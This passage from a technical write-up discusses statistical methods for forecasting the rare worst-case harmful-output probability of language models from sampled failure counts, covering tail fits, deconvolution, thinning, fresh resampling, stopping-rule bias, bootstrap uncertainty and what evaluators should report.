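In the earlier example, every input has p = 0.01 and evaluators sample 100 outputs for each. Extending the line through the expected shares at 0.04 and 0.05 to 10,000 deployment inputs gives a forecast of 0.076. If evaluators also sample 100 outputs for each deployment input, the largest estimate will be 0.06 or 0.07 about 92% of the time. The forecast's average log error would be only 0.07 when measured against the largest estimate, but it is 0.88, or a factor of nearly eight, when measured against the true worst-query risk of 0.01 (own calculations).

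In the earlier heavy-tailed example (α = 1), by contrast, the power law fitted to noisy estimates forecast a worst-query risk of 0.35 for 5,000 inputs instead of the true 0.5. At p = 0.5, 100 outputs give a standard error of only 0.05. The measured maximum would usually be close to the true one, so the test would reveal most of the underestimate. Shared noise therefore mainly hides overestimates, in cases where even the largest p produces only a few failures.

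Both situations may have occurred in the experiment by Jones and colleagues. For topics where the measured maximum exceeded 0.5, noise in the outcome was probably small, so the results are evidence that noisy evaluation estimates can give useful forecasts. For topics where the most harmful queries failed only a few times, agreement between forecast and outcome is much weaker evidence. The published averages combine the two groups.

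### Forecasts for unseen paraphrases

Angell and colleagues tested a different forecast, the probability that at least one of n unseen requests has p above a threshold τ. They used 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, or 7,725 inputs, and estimated p for each input by importance sampling. They randomly assigned 30% of the inputs to an evaluation set and the rest to a deployment set. They applied their formula, 1 − F(τ)ⁿ, to the evaluation estimates and found it reliably approximated the result for the deployment set. They show the agreement in a plot but give no average error.

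This test used the observed shares directly instead of fitting a tail. That is reasonable here because the deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set, but the method can't extrapolate. For any threshold above the largest evaluation estimate, the formula gives a risk of zero however many requests users send (own calculation). Angell and colleagues suggest that their estimates could improve the forecasts of Jones and colleagues, but they did not test this.

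Shared error is a more serious problem here, because a random split gives both sets the same distribution of estimates, errors included. Their results should therefore agree, apart from chance differences, whether or not the estimates are accurate. In the earlier example with two kinds of failure, every input had p = 0.001, but about 5% of the importance-sampling estimates were 0.018 or more. The estimates in either set would then imply about a 99% chance that at least one of 100 requests has p above 0.01, although no input does (own calculation).

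Almost every deployment input was also a new wording of a request already in the evaluation set. Each request had 25 paraphrases, and a random 30% of inputs went into the evaluation set, so the chance that none of a given request's paraphrases ended up there is about 1 in 7,500 (own calculation). To test the forecast on new requests, evaluators would have to keep all paraphrases of a request in the same set.

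The formula also assumes that inputs are independent. That is reasonable if evaluators draw each input at random from the whole pool, but users may try several wordings of the same request. Suppose that 4% of requests are risky, and that a quarter of the wordings of each risky request have p above the threshold. Then 1% of all inputs are above it, and the formula gives a 63% chance that at least one of 100 inputs is. If those 100 inputs are 25 wordings of each of four requests, the chance is only 15% (own calculation). Importance sampling cannot correct this error, because it comes from how the inputs are chosen.

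### A test that would separate noise from other errors

A decisive test would make forecasts from a few outputs per input and compare them with much more accurate measurements of the riskiest deployment inputs:

1. Sample k outputs for each evaluation input, fit the tail and make the forecast.
2. Sample k outputs for each deployment input, and use the counts only to choose candidates for the largest p.
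3. Set those outputs aside and draw a much larger, fresh sample for every candidate.
4. Compare the forecast with the largest of the fresh estimates.

In the example where every input has p = 0.01, suppose evaluators choose 100 candidates from the 10,000 deployment inputs and draw 10,000 fresh outputs for each. This takes a million outputs, as many as the second step. The largest fresh estimate would be about 0.0125, so the forecast of 0.076 would have a measured log error of 0.78. This is close to the true error of 0.88, while the original test would have shown an error of 0.07 (own calculations).

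The list of candidates has to be long enough to include the riskiest input. If one of the 10,000 inputs had p = 0.05 and the rest had p = 0.01, the riskiest input would be left off a list of the top 100 about 36% of the time (own calculation). The test would then underestimate the worst-query risk.

Angell and colleagues' check on their riskiest paraphrases, described earlier, included the third step, but it used only 200 outputs per paraphrase and left out estimates of zero. For one request, the riskiest paraphrase for Phi-4 had an estimated p of 0.0015. If that estimate is right, 200 outputs would contain no harmful answer 74% of the time. In the other 26% of cases, the fresh estimate would average 0.0058, almost four times p (own calculations). A fair comparison needs larger samples and must include the zero estimates.

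Evaluators could isolate sampling noise without new model outputs by starting from exact probabilities. For the multiple-choice questions, Jones and colleagues already computed the exact p for about 100,000 system prompts (the instructions that a developer gives a model before the user's message). Evaluators could draw binomial counts from these probabilities for any k, fit the tail to the simulated estimates, and compare the forecast with both the exact maximum and the forecast from exact probabilities. The difference between the two forecasts would be due entirely to sampling noise. The simulation would leave out judge errors and would apply only to the distribution of p in that data set.

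The gridworld in Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments is small enough to compute exact risk scores, so forecasts from sampled and exact scores could also be compared there. An agent has to reach a goal while avoiding traps, and the risk score measures how far its expected performance falls short of the best possible. Schwarzer and Niekum trained the agent to make its worst scores easier to forecast. When they used one to sixteen sampled attempts per layout instead of exact scores, training reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 6.5 to 29.7. These factors compare forecasts for the agent before and after training, so they don't show how much error the sampling added.

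The average log error is not enough to judge the results, because it treats overestimates and underestimates by the same factor alike. It is also undefined for a forecast of zero, which the largest-estimate baseline gives when no evaluation input has failed. The loss proposed in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* avoids both problems. For a true probability q and a forecast f, it is

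∫ from q to f of (t − q) · (t + ε)^(−h) dt

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite at f = 0, and the exponent h sets how heavily underestimates are penalized relative to overestimates. When ε is negligible, tenfold underestimates and overestimates are penalized equally at h = 1.5, but at h = 2 the loss for the underestimate is about 4.8 times as large (own calculation). Evaluators should also report how often the forecast is too low. Jones and colleagues did so for exact probabilities but not for sampled ones, so their results don't show whether the sampled forecasts of worst-query risk tended to be too high or too low.

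## Correcting the fit and planning the sampling

The errors in sampled failure counts follow a known distribution, so evaluators can include that distribution in the fit instead of treating every estimate as exact. They can also sample more outputs for the inputs whose errors matter most. Both steps reduce the bias from sampling noise, but the forecast beyond the test set still depends on the assumed shape of the tail.

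### Fitting the counts instead of the ratios

A fit to p-hat treats one failure in 100 outputs as a true probability of exactly 0.01. A fit to the counts starts from a candidate distribution of p, calculates how many inputs should show 0, 1, 2 or more failures, and adjusts the distribution until these numbers match the data. If F is the distribution of p across inputs, the expected share of inputs with exactly s failures is

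q_s = ∫ k! / (s! (k − s)!) · p^s · (1 − p)^(k − s) dF(p)

With m_s for the number of inputs that showed s failures, the best fit maximises

m₀ log q₀ + m₁ log q₁ + … + m_k log q_k

Inputs with zero counts enter through m₀ and need no substitute value. The beta-binomial model described earlier is the case in which F is a beta distribution.

For a forecast of the largest p, evaluators only need to assume a shape for the upper tail. They can combine all inputs with fewer than two failures, say, into a single term. This doesn't bring back the sharp-limit error, because the cutoff applies to the count and not to p. If S(t) is the share of inputs with p above t, the expected share with at least s failures is

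∫ S(t) · k! / ((s − 1)! (k − s)!) · t^(s − 1) · (1 − t)^(k − s) dt

where t runs from 0 to 1. This is the exact binomial version of the Poisson integral used earlier. The straight line of the Gumbel-tail method corresponds to S(t) = e^b · (−log t)^|a|, capped at 1, so evaluators can keep that curve and change only how they fit it.

In the heavy-tailed example, where the share of inputs with p above t is 0.0001/t, 1% of inputs show at least two failures in 100 outputs and 0.11% show at least ten. Treating the observed failure rates of 2% and 10% as exact probabilities gave a tail index of 1.37. The count formula produces the same ninefold drop only when α = 1, and with that value the forecast share of inputs with p above 0.5 matches the true value of 0.0002. In a test set of 1,000 inputs, however, only about ten would have two or more failures, and the fitted α would have a standard error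 of about 0.25 (own calculations).

The correction fails if the assumed shape is wrong. Suppose p has an exponential distribution with mean 0.01. Then 25% of inputs show at least two failures and 0.1% show at least ten. A power law that matches those two shares has α = 1.82 and predicts that one input in 26,000 has p above 0.5, when practically none does. The mistake is visible at counts between two and ten. For example, the fitted power law predicts that about five of 1,000 inputs will show at least five failures, but about 31 would (own calculations). Evaluators should therefore compare all the fitted counts with the observed ones, although agreement doesn't confirm the shape beyond the highest observed count.

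### Fits without an assumed shape

The psychologist F. M. Lord studied the same problem in the 1960s, when he tried to estimate how ability varies among people who had each answered only a few test questions. One solution is to choose the distribution with the highest likelihood among all distributions between 0 and 1. Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019) analysed the accuracy of this non-parametric fit in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*. They measured error by the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance probability must move to turn the fitted distribution into the true one.

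For the distribution of the simple ratios p-hat, this error can shrink as slowly as 1/√k, however many inputs there are. The non-parametric fit has an error of order 1/k when k is at most a constant times log m, and of order 1/√(k log m) for somewhat larger k. In the worst case, no method can improve on either rate by more than a constant factor.

These results guarantee less about rare failures than they seem to. The proof for larger k only covers k up to about m^(2/9), so, ignoring constants, k = 100 would require a billion inputs. Vinayak and colleagues conjecture that the result holds up to about m^(2/3), which would require only 1,000. The distance also averages over all inputs, so it gives the tail little weight. Moving one input in 1,000 from p = 0.1 to p = 0.5 changes the distance by only 0.0004 (own calculation).

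The non-parametric fit can remove a false tail. With enough inputs that all have p = 0.01, it concentrates near 0.01, whereas the Gumbel-tail method forecast a worst-query risk of 0.12. But the fit cannot extrapolate beyond the largest observed p-hat, because raising p above that value makes every observed count less likely. Its forecast for a million deployment inputs can therefore be no higher than the largest estimate in the test set. The fit can also be ambiguous, because the best-fitting values of q_s are unique but, as Vinayak and colleagues note, many distributions of p can produce them.

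### Smooth deconvolution

Bradley Efron's method is a compromise between assuming a fixed shape for the density of p and assuming none. It models the logarithm of the density as a smooth curve with a few adjustable coefficients, often five, and chooses the coefficients that make the observed counts most likely. Statisticians call this deconvolution because it separates the distribution of the true values from the noise. *Empirical Bayes deconvolution estimates* (Efron, 2016) reports that fits without an assumed shape converge very slowly in theory, but that smooth parametric fits can give useful estimates from moderate samples.

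Efron (2019), in *Bayes, Oracle Bayes and Empirical Bayes*, calls the choice of a smooth curve "a bet on smoothness". He showed the effect of that choice with 3,200 simulated values drawn from a smooth distribution and observed with normal errors. A fit with five coefficients was smooth, but one with 80 put nearly all the probability on three separate points. The two fits estimated the individual true values almost equally well. Good estimates for typical inputs therefore don't show that a fitted tail has the right shape.

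Assuming a smooth shape can also reduce random error. After two years of trapping butterflies in Malaya, the naturalist Alexander Corbet asked how many new species he would catch in one more year. Similarly, evaluators might ask how many inputs with zero counts would fail if they sampled 50% more outputs. Efron estimated 47.6 ± 4.4 new species from a smooth fit and 45.2 ± 9.3 from a method that assumes no shape. The smooth fit has about half the standard error, but forecasting for 50% more data is much easier than forecasting for a thousand times as many inputs.

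Narasimhan and Efron's *deconvolveR* provides software for the method. The manual, their *Empirical Bayes Deconvolution*, includes a binomial example with 844 cancer patients. Surgeons removed a different number of lymph nodes from each patient, and the fit estimates how the probability that a node is malignant varies between patients. The fit allows only the values 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.99 for this probability, which would be far too coarse for rare failures. Another example, on how often Shakespeare used different words, spaces the allowed values evenly on a logarithmic scale, as evaluators would need to do.

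The method can include a lump of probability at one value, such as p = 0. Narasimhan and Efron tested this on 10,000 simulated values, 90% of which were zero, and found that the fitted density of the nonzero values was inaccurate. The estimated ranges for individual values were still similar to those from an established procedure.

Pooling inputs raises a further problem, which Efron calls relevance. An insurer that pools traffic-accident and flood-damage claims may make its estimates more accurate on average, but the pooled data are a poor basis for judging one flood claim. Likewise, a distribution fitted to a mixture of chemistry and cybersecurity requests can describe the mixture well but give misleading estimates for one chemistry request.

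### What k outputs can reveal

The counts give information only about the first k moments of the distribution of p, which are the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^k. Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017) point out in *Learning Populations of Parameters* that this limit holds however many inputs evaluators test.

With one output per input, the expected share of inputs that fail is the average p, so we can estimate only that average from the counts. If 1% of inputs fail, every input could have p = 0.01, or one input in 100 could have p = 1 and the rest p = 0. The worst-query risk is 0.01 in the first case and 1 in the second.

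With two outputs per input, the expected shares are

- two failures: average of p²
- one failure: 2 · (average of p − average of p²)
- no failures: 1 − 2 · average of p + average of p²

Suppose we sample two outputs per input, and 0.1% of inputs fail twice, 1.8% fail once and 98.1% fail neither time. The average p is then 0.01 and the average p² is 0.001. In one distribution that fits, a tenth of the inputs have p = 0.1 and the rest have p = 0. In another, one input in 268 has p = 0.5 and the rest have p = 0.0082. The worst-query risk is five times as high in the second, but we can't distinguish the two with two outputs per input, however many inputs we sample.

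A third output per input would help in principle, because one input in 10,000 would fail all three times under the first distribution and about one in 2,100 under the second. But a test set of 1,000 inputs would usually contain no such input in either case, so the number of inputs also limits what evaluators can learn (own calculations).

Two outputs per input are sometimes enough to estimate how much the probabilities vary between inputs. Tian and colleagues give the example of many coins, each flipped twice, where heads-heads, heads-tails, tails-heads and tails-tails each occur for a quarter of the coins. Almost every coin must then be close to fair, because if the probabilities of heads varied much around one half, more than half of the coins would show the same side twice.

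This suggests estimating how much p varies across inputs before fitting a tail. For each input, S(S − 1)/(k(k − 1)) is an unbiased estimate of p². Averaging it over inputs and subtracting the square of the average p-hat gives an estimate of the variance of p. For 1,000 inputs that all have p = 0.01, with k = 100, the estimated standard deviation of p would usually be below 0.003. If p instead followed an exponential distribution with the same mean, its standard deviation would be 0.01, so the check easily separates the two cases. It can't rule out a few dangerous inputs, because one input with p = 0.05 among 999 with p = 0.01 changes the variance estimate by much less than its random error (own calculations).

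Tian and colleagues extend this estimate to higher moments and find a distribution on a fine grid that matches them. Their error bound is π/k plus a term that grows roughly as 3^k and shrinks only as 1/√m, so the bound is useless for k = 100. Vinayak and colleagues explain that the high moments are too noisy to match when k is large, and recommend maximum likelihood because it adapts to the amount of data without tuning.

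### Thinning the outputs and extrapolating

Another approach leaves the tail fit as it is and measures how its result changes with the number of outputs. It is a version of simulation extrapolation, or SIMEX, a general method for handling measurement error. The usual version adds artificial noise to the data. With sampled outputs, evaluators can increase the noise by discarding outputs:

1. Fit the tail or calculate the forecast from all k outputs per input.
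2. Keep a random half of the outputs for each input and repeat the calculation.
3. Repeat the second step with many random halves and average the results. Do the same with a quarter of the outputs if there are enough.
4. Plot the results against 1/k and extend the curve to 1/k = 0, which corresponds to an unlimited number of outputs.

The number of failures in a random half of an input's k outputs follows the binomial distribution for k/2 outputs, so thinning reproduces, on average, what a smaller test would have found. The table shows the results of thinning in the heavy-tailed example, starting from 400 outputs per input (own calculations).

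| Outputs per input | Share with p-hat of 0.02 or more | Tail index fitted between 0.02 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0100 | 1.37 |
| 200 | 0.0067 | 1.15 |
| 400 | 0.0057 | 1.07 |
| Line in 1/k through 200 and 400, extended to zero | 0.0048 | 0.99 |
| True value | 0.0050 | 1.00 |

The extrapolated share is 5% too low, compared with 14% too high before the correction. Extrapolation works less well with fewer outputs. With k = 200, the uncorrected share is 33% too high, and a line through the results for k = 100 and k = 200 gives 0.0033, which is 33% too low. The share is only approximately linear in 1/k, and the relationship bends more when the counts are small.

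Extrapolation also adds random error. In a test set of 1,000 inputs with 400 outputs each, the uncorrected count of inputs with an estimated failure probability of at least 0.02 averages 5.7, with a standard deviation of 2.4. The corrected count averages 4.8, with a standard deviation of 2.7. The true expected count is 5, so the correction removes most of the bias but slightly increases the mean squared error. With 10,000 inputs, the bias is larger relative to the random error, and the correction reduces the mean squared error by about a quarter (own calculations).

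The right curve for extrapolation depends on the unknown tail. When all inputs have the same p, the top estimates exceed p by an amount that shrinks roughly as 1/√k. Extrapolating a line in 1/k through the results for k/2 and k would leave about 59% of that excess (own calculation). The threshold should also be a multiple of 1/k at every level of thinning. A threshold of 0.025 requires ten failures in 400 outputs and five in 200, but it requires three in 100, which is a rate of 0.03. This jump in the effective threshold could look like an effect of noise.

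Thinning is still an easy way to spot an unstable forecast. If the forecast changes substantially when evaluators discard half of their outputs, it probably hasn't converged with the full set.

### Fresh samples for the riskiest inputs

To avoid the winner's curse, evaluators can choose the riskiest inputs with one set of outputs and estimate p from another. Each fresh estimate is then correct on average. Splitting existing outputs in half achieves this without generating more, but the estimates from each half are noisier. An input with p = 0.02 has a 36% chance of showing no failures in 50 outputs, compared with 13% in 100. Fresh outputs can't correct the estimate of an input that the selection missed.

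There is also a way to adjust the estimates without a fresh sample. Efron presents a formula by Herbert Robbins for counts with a Poisson distribution, which approximates the binomial when p is small. It gives the average p among inputs with s failures as

(s + 1)/k · (number of inputs with s + 1 failures) / (number with s failures)

In the heavy-tailed example, this formula correctly gives an average p of 0.04 for inputs with five failures in 100 outputs. It needs no assumption about the distribution of p, but it depends on the ratio of two counts, which can be very small. A test set of 1,000 inputs would contain, on average, only 0.5 inputs with exactly five failures and 0.33 with exactly six (own calculations). Efron found the same weakness in the butterfly data, where small irregularities in the counts caused large swings in the estimates.

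Evaluators who use fresh estimates in a tail fit need to be careful about how they rank the inputs. If they keep the order from the first set of outputs, which is partly due to chance, the fresh values vary too little between ranks, and this lowers the forecast. If they sort the inputs again by the fresh estimates, some winner's curse returns. The practical solution is to choose a list much longer than ten inputs, draw a large fresh sample for each, and take the ten largest fresh estimates. The rank formula must still use m, the total number of inputs tested.

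Suppose that 1,000 inputs all have p = 0.01 and evaluators can draw 200,000 outputs in total. If they draw 200 outputs for each input, the Gumbel-tail method forecasts a worst-query risk of about 0.08 for a million inputs. If they instead draw 100 for each input and then 1,000 fresh outputs for each of the 100 inputs with the most failures, the forecast falls to about 0.035 (own calculations). This is still 3.5 times the true value of 0.01, because the fresh estimates are noisy too.

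The omissions are a greater concern in the heavy-tailed example. About ten of 1,000 inputs have p above 0.01, and on average 1.5 of them would show no failure in the first 100 outputs. Most of these missed inputs have p close to 0.01. Of the five inputs with p above 0.02, only about 0.2 would be missed on average (own calculations). The list therefore loses more inputs from the lower end of the top ten, which makes the fitted tail somewhat too flat.

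### Many inputs or many outputs

For a fixed total number of outputs, testing more inputs reduces how far evaluators must extrapolate, but leaves fewer outputs for each input. The effect on noise depends on the tail index. The table shows the expected number of failures, kp, for the input with the tenth-largest p when evaluators draw 100,000 outputs in total and one input in 100 has p above 0.01 (own calculations).

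| Inputs and outputs per input | α = 2/3 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 inputs, 1,000 outputs | 0.3 | 1 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 inputs, 100 outputs | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10,000 inputs, 10 outputs | 3.2 | 1 | 0.3 |

With α = 1, testing ten times as many inputs makes the tenth-largest p ten times as high, which exactly offsets the smaller number of outputs per input. More inputs reduce the noise if the tail is heavier, and more outputs per input reduce it if the tail is lighter. For a straight line in ψ with slope a, the better choice switches where −log p equals |a|. With a slope of −8, more outputs per input are better when the tenth-largest p is above about 0.0003, and more inputs are better below that (own calculation).

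The comparison applies only while p is well below 1 and k is well above the number of failures. With ten outputs per input, every estimate is a multiple of 0.1, and the counts determine only ten moments of the distribution. None of the splits in the table gives a reliable fit when α = 1. The earlier rule of thumb would require ten million outputs if evaluators divided them equally.

Sampling some inputs more than others can take far fewer outputs than sampling all of them equally. Jones and colleagues propose that evaluators stop sampling an input once the results suggest that it won't be among the riskiest, but they did not test this. In the heavy-tailed example, with p starting at 0.0001, about 50 of 1,000 inputs show at least one failure in 100 outputs. Drawing 1,000 more outputs for each of those 50 brings the total to about 150,000, compared with 1.1 million if every input received 1,100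 (own calculation).

The best way to allocate outputs among inputs depends on the forecast. Kazdan and colleagues derive an allocation for pass@k, the chance of at least one failure in k attempts, by treating each p as known, and then substitute p-hat into the formula. The number of outputs for an input should be proportional to √(p(1 − p)^(2k − 1)), which is highest at p = 1/(2k). For a forecast of 1,000 attempts, an input with p = 0.0005 should receive about 3,000 times as many outputs as one with p = 0.01 (own calculation). Forecasting the worst-query risk requires nearly the opposite allocation, so a developer who needs both forecasts can't rely on an adaptive plan designed for only one.

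### Bias from stopping rules

Using the results to decide when to stop sampling biases the simple ratio p-hat. Suppose that evaluators draw 50 outputs for an input with p = 0.01, stop if none fails, and otherwise draw 50 more. The ratio of all failures to all outputs then averages 0.007. This is too low because later outputs can dilute an unusually high early failure rate, but no more outputs are drawn to correct an early estimate of zero. The opposite rule, stopping at the first failure, makes the estimate too high, as in the jailbreak data described earlier.

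A tail fit uses the inputs for which sampling continued after at least one failure in the first 50 outputs. Among such inputs with p = 0.01, the ratio of failures to outputs averages 0.018 over all 100 outputs and 0.01 over the second 50 (own calculations). An estimate can therefore be too low on average across all inputs but too high on average for the inputs in the fit.

A likelihood based on the counts avoids this bias if it includes every input with its own number of outputs. An input that stopped after 50 outputs without a failure contributes the average of (1 − p)^50 over the distribution of p, and one with s failures in 100 contributes the average of p^s · (1 − p)^(100 − s). The earlier argument by Kazdan and colleagues for the beta-binomial model applies to any distribution of p. Because the stopping rule changes the chance of ending with a low count, evaluators can't combine the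 low counts into one term with the ordinary binomial formula.

Each output must also be an independent draw with the same p. No choice of stopping rule or likelihood corrects for attempts that use the results of earlier ones, such as a jailbreak that the attacker rewrites after each refusal, and Kazdan and colleagues exclude methods that work this way.

### Uncertainty in the forecast

A single forecast can have a large random error that isn't visible from the forecast alone. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates as future work, along with checks of which extreme-value family fits best. The usual way to estimate this error is the bootstrap, which draws many artificial data sets similar to the real one and repeats the whole calculation on each.

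The simplest bootstrap draws m inputs at random from the test set, with replacement, and keeps each input's count. This captures both the variation between inputs and the randomness of the outputs, because both contributed to the original counts. Redrawing the outputs as well, using each p-hat as the true probability, would add binomial noise a second time, because p-hat already contains it. For inputs that all have p = 0.01, with k = 100, the standard deviation of the estimates would rise from 0.010 to 0.014 (own calculation). An input with no failures in the original data would also never fail in the redrawn data.

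A better two-level bootstrap starts from the distribution fitted to the counts. Narasimhan and Efron use it for the cancer data:

1. Draw a new probability for each patient from the fitted distribution.
2. Draw a new count from the binomial distribution with that probability and the patient's original number of lymph nodes.
3. Fit the distribution again, and repeat the procedure 1,000 times.

To apply this method to a risk forecast, evaluators replace patients with inputs and nodes with outputs, and record the forecast from each artificial data set. The spread of the forecasts reflects both sources of randomness, and the difference between their average and the original forecast estimates the bias. If a stopping rule determined how many outputs were sampled, the second step must use the same rule. The main weakness is that every artificial data set is generated from the assumed shape of the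 tail. If that shape is wrong, the forecasts can agree closely and still all be wrong in the same direction.

Efron describes a related correction that replaces the original distribution with the average of the refitted ones. In his simulated example, this made the distribution 27% wider with 50 observations and 11% wider with 100, but had little effect with several hundred. These figures describe the spread of the whole distribution, and the extreme tail may need far more data.

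The simple bootstrap also handles extreme values poorly. About 63% of the artificial data sets contain the input with the largest p-hat, so the maximum is the same in most of them (own calculation). The smaller subsets that Morozov uses for his confidence intervals avoid this problem, but those intervals don't correct for sampling noise.

Even when the tail is known exactly, the largest p among n inputs varies by chance, with a 90% range from Q_p(n/3) to about Q_p(20n). In the original example of the line in ψ, the forecast for 10,000 inputs was 0.0056, and this range is 0.0026 to 0.028 (own calculations). Evaluators can include this variation by drawing a random maximum from each bootstrapped tail.

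### Conservative bounds on the tail index

Evaluators who most want to avoid underestimating risk can lower the fitted α, as Gösgens and colleagues propose. With exact values and a perfect power law, multiplying the Hill estimate from the ten largest values by 0.54 leaves a 5% chance that the result exceeds the true α. With the 21 largest values, a factor of two thirds is enough (own calculations).

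Sampling noise can use up this margin. In the heavy-tailed example, noise raised the estimate of α to about 1.77. Multiplying that by 0.54 gives 0.96, barely below the true value of 1, so a bound meant to be safe 95% of the time would be safe only about half the time (own calculation). Evaluators should correct for noise before they apply the bound, or fit only the inputs with many failures.

The guarantee also requires the observed values to be far enough into the tail. Gösgens and colleagues show that no useful estimator can keep the chance of an overestimate low for all heavy-tailed distributions at once. However many inputs are tested, the power law might begin beyond the largest value that the test is likely to include. The only estimators that would be safe in every such case approach zero as the data grow, regardless of the actual tail.

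### What to report

A reader can check a forecast from sampled probabilities, or repeat it with another method, if the evaluators publish:

- the number of failures and outputs for every input, including inputs with no failures
- how they chose the inputs, when they stopped sampling, and whether they reused the selection outputs in the estimates
- the sampling temperature and the judge's measured error rates
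- the number of values in the tail fit, the smallest failure count among them, and any ties
- the observed counts beside the counts that the fitted distribution predicts
- the forecast with all outputs, with half of them, and after any correction for noise
- an uncertainty range, with a statement of whether it includes the randomness of the deployment maximum
- fresh estimates for the riskiest inputs, with the number of outputs behind each one
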